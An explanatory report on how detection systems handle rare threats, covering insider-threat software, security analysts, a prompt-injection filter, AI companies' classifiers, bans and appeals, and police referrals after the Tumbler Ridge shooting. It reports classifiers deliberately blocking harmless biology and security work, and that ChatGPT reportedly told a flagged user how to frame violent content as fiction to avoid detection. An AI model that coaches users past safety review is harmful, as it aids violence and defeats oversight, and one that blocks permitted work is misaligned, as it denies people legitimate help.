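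An employee who changes projects will look unusual compared with their own past behaviour, but Young and colleagues warn that one who starts stealing gradually may not. Comparing employees with their colleagues can flag someone just for being the only person in a team who runs the backups, and it may miss several colleagues who are stealing together.

Some detectors look for a particular kind of insider instead. The "Saboteur" detector looks for technical staff who become hostile or lose contact with colleagues and then do things like altering log files. The "Fraudster" detector looks for non-technical staff under personal stress. It infers this stress partly from early logins and late logouts, which a deadline can also cause.

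### Invented insiders

Real insider cases are rare and employers seldom share their logs, so many researchers use synthetic data from CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. *Insight-LLM* (2025) describes two versions, both covering an imaginary company from January 2010 to June 2011.

| Version | Employees | Planted insiders | Recorded activities | Malicious activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
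| r4.2 | 1,000 | 70 | 32.8 million | 7,316 |
| r5.2 | 2,000 | 99 | 79.9 million | 10,306 |

Between 5% and 7% of the employees in the data are malicious, presumably far more than in an ordinary company. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) adds that the data contain few kinds of behaviour and predate the chat threads and shared documents of a modern office.

*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) reports strong results on CERT. Its full system cut false alarms from about 80 a day to 6 and caught 81% of the insiders, and 58% of the employees it flagged were insiders. CERT is synthetic, though the study presents it as real company data. If 5–7% of the employees tested were insiders, as in the two versions above, then in a company where 0.2% of employees are insiders, only 3.5–5% of those the same system flagged would be insiders.

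The study also gives enough information to recalculate precision for single days. Of its 76,622 user-days, 966 were malicious. Of the days flagged by the email-only version, 22.5% were malicious, so a flag multiplied the odds that a day was malicious by about 23.

The table compares this version with two language models, both since superseded, that *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) tested on 381 ordinary logs and four insider logs. The 0.08% base rate comes from the company test described below. The last column is for a hypothetical company of 5,500 people with one malicious insider a year, who acts on ten of the staff's roughly 1.4 million working days. It uses one log as a rough equivalent of one user-day.

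| Detector | Base rate in the test | Precision in the test | Precision at 0.08% | Precision with one insider a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid framework, email only | 1.3% | 22.5% | 1.8% | 1 in 6,000 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | 1.0% | 9.4% | 0.8% | 1 in 14,000 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.2% | 1 in 61,000 |

The reported error rates imply that the language models Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o both caught nearly all the insider logs. But Sonnet 3.7 also flagged 10% of the harmless logs, and GPT-4o flagged 45%.

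### Insiders planted in a real company

The most realistic public tests come from ADAMS, a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2011 to 2016. The programme used anonymised records from a real organisation with about 5,500 employees. Each month a separate team, led by CERT, invented malicious activity based on past insider cases and added it to the records of a few real employees. The developers of the PRODIGAL system then ran their detectors without knowing what the team had added.

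About 0.2% of employees and 0.08% of user-days contained planted activity. The main scenario in September 2012 was a group of three insiders stealing intellectual property to start a rival company. That month had 98 planted user-days. For two of the detectors, the table shows how many of those user-days ranked near the top.

| User-days reviewed, starting from the top | Found by a general anomaly detector (AUROC 0.970) | Found by a detector for an "ambitious leader" who recruits other thieves (AUROC 0.806) |
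|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 9 |
| 100 | 2 | 12 |
| 500 | 3 | 43 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 46 |
| 5,000 | 72 | 48 |

An employer that could review only 500 user-days a month would find 43 of the planted ones with the specialised detector and three with the general detector, even though the general detector has a much higher AUROC. The specialised detector's AUROC is lower partly because it ignored 33 planted days that didn't fit its assumptions, but their low ranking hardly matters to an analyst who reviews only the top of the list.

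The specialised detector did well because the planted scenario resembled the one it was built for. The developers couldn't count on such a match, so they also combined their detectors' scores into a single ranking. *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*, by Goldberg, Young and colleagues, reports a 16-month test of this combined ranking on 54 planted cases of 28 kinds. Its monthly AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.93. In 13 of the 16 months it was within 5% of the best single detector, which nobody could have identified in advance.

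An analyst can catch an insider without finding every malicious day. In October 2012 the planting team added two groups of three conspirators each. The best detector ranked a day from one group 13th and a day from the other 17th out of about 150,000, so an analyst working down the list would have reached both groups within 17 reviews. This is the strongest result in PRODIGAL's favour, although the developers needed the answer key to know which detector was best that month.

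The tests could not show how many innocent employees the software would put under suspicion for each real insider. The developers assumed that all the real activity was legitimate, and Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure true precision, recall or false-alarm rates without knowing which real employees, if any, were threats. Each planted case also fitted within a calendar month. CERT had found that two-thirds of known insider cases develop in less than a month, so the tests left out the third that take longer.

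Reardon, Goldberg and Phillips wrote in their final report, *Proactive Detection of Insider Threats with Graph Analysis and Learning (PRODIGAL)* (2017), that precision and recall "did not provide meaningful insights" because there were so few malicious insiders. They also called the false-positive rate "exceptionally high", probably meaning the share of flags that were false, and blamed the imbalance between malicious and harmless days. An employer needs these figures to decide whether to buy such a system. They left tests with working analysts to future research.

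### What analysts mean by a false alarm

Many organisations send security alerts to a security operations centre, a team that monitors their networks. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who worked in such teams and interviewed 21 from seven centres. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false positives and two disagreed. These answers reflect the analysts' impressions rather than measured error rates.

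The analysts used "false alarm" for an alert with no real security event behind it. They used "benign trigger" for an alert that correctly detects something the organisation has a legitimate reason to allow, such as an outdated version of Java that an old system needs. They attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers.

A benign trigger still counts against precision, but a more accurate detector wouldn't help, because it would detect the old version of Java just as reliably. Instead, the analyst or the software must be given the company's reason for keeping it. An employee who copies thousands of files because a manager asked for them creates the same problem. An earlier study found that analysts did not regard false positives as a serious problem, perhaps because they weren't counting benign triggers.

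Alerts can vastly outnumber attacks. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses 115 million alerts collected over four years from the centre that protects a supercomputing facility at the University of Illinois. When presenting the study, Yang (2024) listed 227 reports of true attacks there over 20 years. Even if all of them had happened in those four years, there would have been about 500,000 alerts for each attack.

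Analysts who see constant false alarms may begin to trust all alarms less, a problem known as alert fatigue. Alahmadi and colleagues give the example of the US retailer Target, which lost customers' card data to hackers in 2013. Its new $1.6 million detection system spotted the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to headquarters in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Security staff had also turned off the feature that would have deleted the malware automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the alarm met with scepticism, but one case can't show how often fatigue causes such mistakes.

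Analysts can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 analysts six cases built from real alarms at their own centre. The analysts correctly judged whether the alarm was true in 83% of their answers, but only 39% of their explanations identified the cause. Neither expertise nor confidence predicted who would explain the cases well. One alarm came from a routine scan by the company's own server, which analysts could confirm by looking up the server in a database. An analyst who guesses correctly that such an alarm is harmless may make the same guess when an intruder scans the network. The study covered a single centre, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

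### Missing what is rare

People miss a larger share of the targets they are looking for when those targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools among other objects in cluttered images, a task modelled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

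Fleck and Mitroff objected in 2007 that many of these misses were slips, because volunteers who keep answering "no" start to press the key automatically. When they let volunteers correct their last answer, the effect largely disappeared. In later experiments with harder images, more like X-rays of luggage, the effect persisted even when volunteers could correct themselves.

Experts at work also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 without it into a hospital's normal screening over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, and missed 12%.

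In a 2007 follow-up, Wolfe and colleagues found that rarity made people less willing to say "yes" without making them worse at telling targets from other objects. Reviewers in effect set a higher threshold, so they miss more targets but also raise fewer false alarms. This may be reasonable when targets are rare, but it is dangerous if a missed target is far worse than a second look.

Reading a log is different from searching an image, so these miss rates may not apply to security analysts. The agency that screened a million people flagged 10,009, including nine of the ten who were dangerous. If its reviewers missed 30% of those nine, they would find about six. The real miss rate could be higher, since fewer than one flagged person in 1,000 is dangerous.

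### Accepting the machine's verdict

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can have the opposite effect. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced graded 82% and 46% correctly.

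People may also stop looking for problems that the machine hasn't flagged. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with a simulated flight task in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Volunteers with a computer aid missed 41% of the events that it failed to announce, while volunteers without an aid missed 3% of the same events. If managers assume that insider-threat software will catch thefts, they could become worse at noticing the ones it misses.

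It is hard to predict whether reviewers will dismiss too many alerts or accept too many, but it probably depends partly on the feedback they get. An analyst who closes 50 alerts a day and sees that nearly all were harmless will learn to expect the next one to be harmless too. Michigan's fraud investigators got less of this feedback, because many people they wrongly accused never appealed.

### A review queue hidden in a false-positive rate

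Published error rates can hide how much work a detector leaves to people. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) found this when they audited their own system, CASCADE, in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*. CASCADE checks text for malicious instructions before the text reaches an AI model that uses outside tools. It can allow a request, block it or refer it to a person.

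The test of CASCADE used 3,479 attacks and 1,521 harmless requests. Calculating error rates required deciding whether a referral counts as a flag.

| | Referrals count as flags | Only blocked requests count as flags |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 11.7% | 1.5% |
| True-positive rate | 94.8% | 0.8% |

Quoting the 1.5% on its own would make CASCADE look misleadingly accurate, because it blocked only 51 of the 5,000 requests and referred 3,424 (68.5%) to a person. Quoting the 1.5% beside the 94.8% would be worse, because CASCADE can't achieve both figures under the same definition.

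The 68.5% doesn't predict the workload in real use, because 70% of the test requests were attacks. CASCADE referred 155 of the 1,521 harmless requests, or about 10%. At that rate, a service with 100,000 requests a day, 100 of them attacks, would send about 10,300 to its reviewers, and fewer than 1% of those would be attacks. At one minute each, reviewing them would take more than 20 full-time staff. The real workload may be even higher, because nearly half of the harmless test requests were copies of others inside a standard piece of text, and CASCADE let these through much more often.

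In another version, a language model reviewed part of the queue before any person saw it. This cut referrals from 68.5% to 38.6% of the test requests, but only by blocking more requests, and the number of harmless requests blocked rose from 23 to 72. The model also judged 90 referred requests harmless, and was right about 57 of them, but CASCADE's rules did not let it clear any. If referrals count as flags, both versions have the same error rates, so the published rates would not reflect the shorter queue or the extra harmless requests blocked.

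### When human review helps

A reviewer can correct a weak detector's mistakes by using evidence the detector did not have. Senator and colleagues say that telling a malicious insider from a harmless one often requires personnel records, organisation charts, project assignments and working hours. If the engineer who copied 400 files was moving to a new laptop on the IT department's instructions, a reviewer who can see the request can close the case in a minute. A reviewer who sees only the log and a high score has little basis for rejecting the alert. Hiding the score until the reviewer has reached a view might reduce automation bias, but it wouldn't supply the missing evidence.

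Reviewers also need enough time. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each user-day would need about a month to review the 1,000 ranked highest in PRODIGAL's September test. With the general anomaly detector, that analyst would see 11 of the 98 planted days. It would take about five analysts to see 72 of them. If the company had only one malicious insider a year, who acted on ten days, those five analysts would review 60,000 user-days a year to find at most ten malicious ones.

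Few people could stay alert under those conditions, but training may help. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep a good threshold when targets became rare again. An employer could run similar sessions with planted cases. These could make reviewers less reluctant to say "yes", but wouldn't give them more evidence about the employee.

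If an employee has permission to open a file and might sell it next year, logs and personnel records may not distinguish that employee from an honest colleague. The polygraph study had a similar problem with employees who failed the test. An employer can still limit what everyone can copy. Requiring a second person to approve large transfers to removable drives would delay honest employees as well as thieves, but the employer would not need to tell them apart.

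## How AI companies detect misuse: blocked requests, banned accounts and appeals

AI companies also use software that blocks requests on the most dangerous subjects, whoever sends them. This avoids having to judge each user's intent, but it also stops people who have good reasons for asking. The companies judge users individually too, and one of them banned more than 11 million accounts in the first half of 2026.

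### From a message to a ban

A company first trains its model to refuse harmful requests, then adds safety classifiers to catch what gets past that training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses versions of Claude as classifiers. Several can run during one conversation, each checking for a different kind of harm (Anthropic, *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report*, 2026). To detect images of child abuse, the company also compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known images. Anthropic made 15,079 child-safety reports in the first half of 2026, of which 12,614 came from fingerprint matches and 2,018 from a classifier for uncatalogued material (Anthropic, 2026).

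OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) says that a message to ChatGPT can seem harmless on its own but form part of a worrying pattern across several conversations. The company's software flags accounts as well as conversations. Trained reviewers then read the flagged material along with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour, because the software may detect a warning sign without capturing the user's intent. The reviewers can dismiss the case, find a violation or pass it on for a deeper investigation. In the most serious cases, OpenAI contacts the police. When it bans a user, it also closes their other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones, but the user can appeal.

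Many users get a warning first. In its 2024 report under the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online services, OpenAI describes software that counts each account's violations, sends warnings and can end access for repeat offenders. A novelist who writes about poisonings might set off the same classifier repeatedly. Human review reduces the risk of a mistaken ban, and OpenAI says people typically decided on the individual violations that could lead to one. OpenAI's April description doesn't include the number of conversations the software flags or the number of those that reviewers clear.

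### What a refusal rate measures

The best-documented blocking classifiers are Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are trained on synthetic examples based on a written list of what to allow and what to block. They mainly guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the prototype refused too many harmless requests, but an updated version raised refusal rates by only 0.38%.

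Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a successor on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025. It ran in "shadow" mode, recording its verdicts without acting on them, and would have refused 0.05% of queries. The fall from 0.38% overstates the new design's effect, because their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. Researchers also partly choose the refusal rate. For the earlier systems in the paper, they set thresholds to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, then compared how well each system resisted attacks.

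The 0.05% includes both correct and mistaken refusals. Since nearly all queries are harmless, the false-positive rate can't be much higher than that, but the precision could be almost anything. Suppose one query in 100,000 is a real attempt to get help with a biological weapon, and the classifier catches them all. Out of a million queries it would refuse 500, of which 10 would be real attempts, so its precision would be 2%. The classifier may still be worth using, since a refusal usually does the user little harm and a biological weapon could kill a great many people.

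The system works in two stages. The first uses little compute to check the model's internal activity and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, which checks the text itself. The system refuses about one in 110 of the queries passed on. As in Senator's staged screening, a flag from the first stage leads only to a closer look, according to Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of these two kinds of classifier were more independent of each other than those of two text classifiers, which makes the second check more useful.

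The average refusal rate across all traffic doesn't show how often particular users are refused. Most people never ask a chatbot about pathogens, but a microbiologist who does so every day will have far more than one in 2,000 requests refused.

### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time. It also gave a few trusted organisations Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. If a classifier detects that a request to Fable 5 is about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or is an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions.

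That percentage includes correct blocks, as The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, so it is not a false-positive rate either. A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US took it for one and reported many more blocks of legitimate security work than such a rate would produce. But the percentage covers all sessions, so it can be right even if security staff are blocked much more often. It is also measured per session, not per query. If each query has a 0.25% chance of a fallback, about 5% of sessions with 20 queries will have at least one.

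Outside testers came closer to measuring false positives, because their test questions presumably involved no bad intent. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions it was asked.

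Many of these blocks were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin", and that it made this margin much larger for Fable 5. Later in June, after Amazon researchers found a way round the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stopped their technique more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding, but Anthropic did not say how many more.

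Anthropic has since narrowed the safeguards, but most of the figures it has published are relative:

- **Biology, August 2026.** Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. An update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing, mostly by allowing everyday health and educational questions.
- **Cybersecurity, September 2026.** Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, attributes the gap to cyber safeguards that interrupted tasks unrelated to security.
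- **All requests, November 2026.** Early tests of Fable 5.2 found a 55% drop in blocked requests, and the company considers the new safeguards no weaker than the previous model's, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

A cut of 85% does not show how many harmless biology questions the classifier still blocks. The classifier may have become better at telling harmless questions from dangerous ones, or it may just have become more lenient. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally catches dangerous requests, but it gives no miss rate.

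A false-positive rate also depends on how a false positive is defined. In its documentation for Fable 5.1, Anthropic defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". Fable 5 still blocks professional virology on purpose, so a vaccine researcher whose request it blocks is not a false positive by this definition, though she is by the usual one, because she is harmless and the classifier flagged her. A company that uses the narrower definition could lower its false-positive rate just by adding to the uses it intends to block.

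An accident at Anthropic gave some idea of how rare real misuse can be. For 11 months, the company's biological and chemical weapons classifiers did not run on its platforms for human feedback, where about 50,000 people had access to its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a language model later searched the roughly 133 million exchanges and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, about nine per million exchanges. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from people whose job was to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found a handful that might have had both good and bad uses, but no clear misuse. The search may have missed some cases, and people paid to chat with a model may differ from the public.

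### The same request from a defender and an attacker

Companies often hire penetration testers to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. A tester may ask an AI model for the same program a criminal would ask for, in the same words. Suppose 999 testers make this request for every criminal who does. A classifier can separate these 1,000 people from people who want help with a spreadsheet, but if their requests are identical, it can't tell from the text which of them is the criminal. Based on the text alone, the odds that any given sender is the criminal are 1 to 999.

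Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups. It blocks "prohibited" uses such as writing ransomware, and intends to allow harmless ones such as fixing known flaws. Between them are low-risk requests, many of which it allows, and high-risk ones such as developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). It acknowledges that high-risk requests are part of a security professional's daily work, and that legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and with whose authorisation. It still blocks these high-risk requests until it has better ways to identify legitimate users. OpenAI likewise counts dual-use activity as abuse if the person has malicious intent or lacks authorisation, but a classifier can't reliably infer either from a prompt.

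Legitimate and harmful requests can also look alike in biology. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone planning a poisoning might ask about the same components and describe the work as drug research.

### Checking who is asking

Both companies now offer verified access, which adds evidence that the text of a request lacks. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, individuals can confirm their identity online, and companies can apply for a whole team. Most defenders then use the standard model with fewer refusals, while OpenAI offers a more permissive model for work such as penetration testing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations to apply for Mythos through separate programmes for cybersecurity and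 the life sciences.

Suppose verification admits 90% of the testers in the earlier example and 1% of the criminals. About one in 90,000 verified users would be a criminal, so the company could safely block much less among them. Among unverified users, the share of criminals would rise from one in 1,000 to about one in 100. A student or freelance researcher who couldn't pass the check would look about ten times as suspicious as before, even if their behaviour hadn't changed.

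Verification shows who someone is and perhaps where they work, but a verified user can still be an insider threat. The Next Web reports that a few contractors for Anthropic's data suppliers exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. Providers therefore want to keep monitoring users they have approved. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* says OpenAI may limit its permissive models where it can't see the user or the purpose, including for customers whose data it does not retain.

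### The dispute over silent downgrades

Anthropic told Fable 5's users when a cybersecurity or biology request fell back to the older model, but not when some requests related to advanced AI development did. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Anthropic disclosed these silent downgrades only in a 319-page safety document. AI researchers objected, and within days of the launch the company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make these fallbacks visible. It continued to downgrade the requests, citing national security and its ban on using its models to build competing systems.

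One reason for not telling users about blocks is that an attacker who sees every block can keep rewording the request until it gets through. But users who don't know about a flag can't report that it was wrong, so the company loses complaints that would help it find its mistakes. Users may also blame the model for a poor answer, and a researcher testing the model might unknowingly record the older model's results.

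### Eleven million bans

Anthropic publishes totals for bans and appeals every six months. The first three columns of figures come from its four reports for late 2024 to early 2026, and the percentages are calculated from those columns.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Overturned share of appeals | Overturned share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
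| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In the latest period, bans rose about eightfold and successful appeals about 25-fold. The detectors may have become less accurate, Anthropic may have banned more people for reasons that are easy to disprove, or reviewers may have become more willing to restore accounts. The first two reports mention only violations of Anthropic's usage policy. The later two add its terms of service and its rules on which countries it serves, so many of the 11.4 million bans may not have involved anything dangerous. This change in wording can't fully explain the jump, however, because it came one period earlier. Anthropic does not break down the bans by reason or say how many a person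 reviewed. It banned about 63,000 accounts a day, so software probably made most of the decisions.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless accounts that Anthropic banned, so neither 10.6% nor 0.37% is that rate. Anthropic doesn't publish how many harmless accounts it has. If there were 100 million and the only wrongful bans were the 42,000 it overturned, the rate would be about 0.04%.

Neither percentage gives the share of bans that were wrong, because only 3.5% of banned users appealed and they may differ greatly from the rest. People with a good case have more reason to appeal, which would make 10.6% too high for bans in general. But an innocent user with a free account may not bother to appeal, or may open another account instead. If 10.6% of all bans were wrong, that would be about 1.2 million accounts. Assuming the appeal decisions were correct, the share of wrongful bans could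 be anywhere from 0.37%, if everyone who didn't appeal deserved the ban, to about 97%, if none of them did.

Some appeal decisions may be wrong, and some appeals probably concern bans from an earlier period. The totals also do not measure misuse that Anthropic missed, a common problem called verification bias. To estimate the share of wrongful bans, the company could ask experienced reviewers to re-examine a random sample of banned accounts, including those whose owners never appealed. Even a few hundred accounts would narrow the range considerably.

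OpenAI reveals less. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists totals for government requests and child-safety reports, but none for bans or appeals.

### What the EU reports reveal

The DSA requires companies to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports in a new standard format, which cover eight large platforms in the second half of 2025. The platforms themselves reported the first three columns of figures below.

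The last column is calculated from the other three. If a is accuracy, p is precision and r is recall, and all three describe the same cases, the share of those cases that broke the rules must be:

share = (1 − a) / ((1 − r) + r × (1 − p) / p)

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
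| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Over 100% |

Accuracy is a poor measure of detection when violations are rare. YouTube's figures suggest that its software missed more than 99% of violations but still classified 98.9% of the content correctly.

X and TikTok report far better figures, but these seem to come from cases in which most of the content broke the rules. TikTok's figures imply that 96% of it did, so software that flagged everything would have a precision of 96%. The platforms may have tested mainly on posts that their software or users had already flagged, in which case the recall figures leave out violations nobody noticed. Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same cases, because a precision of 94% and a recall of 95% would make its accuracy at least 88%, which is higher than the accuracy it reported.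 It may have combined results from different countries in different ways.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Platforms must record individual moderation decisions in a public database, but Trujillo and colleagues found that these records often didn't match the platforms' own reports. YouTube, for example, reported taking about 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative under its terms, but the database contained about 170,000 such actions.

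The AI companies' reports contain even less about errors. OpenAI's report for 2024 has a section on accuracy and possible error rates, but gives no error rate. In it, OpenAI says that experts regularly review the human moderators' work, and that a new moderation model did 42% better than the old one on an internal test. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* gives no error rate either and refers readers to separate data files. It also explains that OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions, so the suspension total overstates how many people lost access. The overview of Anthropic's report contains no error rate, and the report covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the law.

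OpenAI will soon have to disclose more. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which brings it under the strictest rules of the EU's Digital Services Act (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). Those rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Anthropic said it was well below that number in the six months to October 2025.

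## When a flagged chatbot user is reported to the police

An AI company can restore an account it banned by mistake, but if it reports a user to the police by mistake, officers may visit the person's home before anyone notices the error. This is a reason to report few users, but someone the company decides not to report may go on to kill, as happened in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge in February 2026.

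### What happened in Tumbler Ridge

In 2025 OpenAI set up an internal channel called AutoInvestigator, in which software alerts staff to ChatGPT users who seem to be moving towards violence. The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, says the company set up the channel after a man who had asked ChatGPT about explosives blew up a car in Las Vegas.

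In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in British Columbia. Over several days she had described scenarios involving gun violence, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police. The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account.

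Van Rootselaar then opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who return did not catch. Mark Follman, a journalist at *Mother Jones* magazine, later reviewed large parts of both accounts. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) summarises his findings. ChatGPT reportedly explained why OpenAI had flagged the first account, and advised presenting violent content as fiction to avoid another flag. The last exchanges, on the day of the attack, were about the timing of past shootings.

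On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them only after the attack (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI contacted RCMP about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account after attack*, 2026).

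In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. A week later, victims' families filed seven lawsuits, which also accuse the company of selling a defective product that reinforced violent thoughts (Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026)). People who had been at the school filed 30 more on 2 September. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), British Columbia sued on 21 September to recover costs such as rebuilding the school and to get a court order changing how OpenAI handles such conversations.

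The two sides disagree about how OpenAI made its decision in June 2025. The table draws mainly on *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) and Claims Journal (2026).

| | What OpenAI has stated | What the plaintiffs allege |
|---|---|---|
| What the review found | No credible and imminent planning | A credible threat to real people, which the safety team wanted to report |
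| Who decided | Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, had no part in it, and the investigators do not report to him | Lehane or someone under him overruled the safety team, and Altman approved |
| Why | Politics and public relations played no role | To protect the company's reputation |
| The second account | OpenAI did not know of it until after the attack | OpenAI failed to act on it |

The Wall Street Journal's account supports one of the plaintiffs' claims, that some staff wanted to call the police, but it doesn't show who overruled them or why. Follman asked OpenAI whether its software ever flagged the second account, but had received no answer by late September.

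### The old criterion and the new one

OpenAI decides whether to flag an account, whether to ban it and whether to tell the police, with a separate threshold for each decision. Van Rootselaar's first account met the thresholds for flagging and banning. In a letter to Canadian ministers 16 days after the attack, OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained why the company had not told the police (O'Leary, 2026). Reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which the company required for a referral at the time.

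A plan is credible if the person seems to mean it and could carry it out, and imminent if it is due to happen soon. The attack came eight months after the ban, so the reviewers may have been right in June 2025 that nothing was imminent. A rule that requires imminence covers someone who names a school and a day but excludes someone who will attack next year, however sure the reviewers are about that person.

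O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be about to commit violence without discussing the target, means and timing in a conversation. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. She wrote that, under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it found the account today.

OpenAI still describes the standard as "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", so the main change is in what counts as evidence. Reviewers can now infer the danger from the rest of the conversation when the user hasn't stated a plan. But if the June 2025 account now qualifies, reviewers must also be reading "imminent" more loosely.

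In effect, OpenAI has lowered its threshold for calling the police, so it will refer more people who would have attacked someone and more who would not. The outside experts could offset some of the extra mistakes if they are better at telling the two groups apart, but OpenAI has published no evidence on whether they are.

According to the letter, some of these changes were made several months before the attack. They didn't help in this case, presumably because nobody applied them to accounts that OpenAI had already banned. O'Leary promised better detection of returning users and regular reviews of the software's thresholds, but did not mention reviewing old bans.

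### How well anyone can predict violence

The old criterion, which required a specific plan, would miss most attackers even if they told a chatbot everything they told other people. Only 35 of the 170 US mass shooters in the study described earlier had given anyone specific plans.

Some people may tell a chatbot more than they would tell a friend. Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, told the New York Times that a conversation with a chatbot is in some ways easier to judge than a search query because it contains much more. He also said that harmless people write alarming things, including novelists, people indulging a fantasy and researchers testing how the chatbot reacts. Van Rootselaar's second account shows how hard it can be to tell these people from dangerous users, since she reportedly learned to present her requests as hypothetical.

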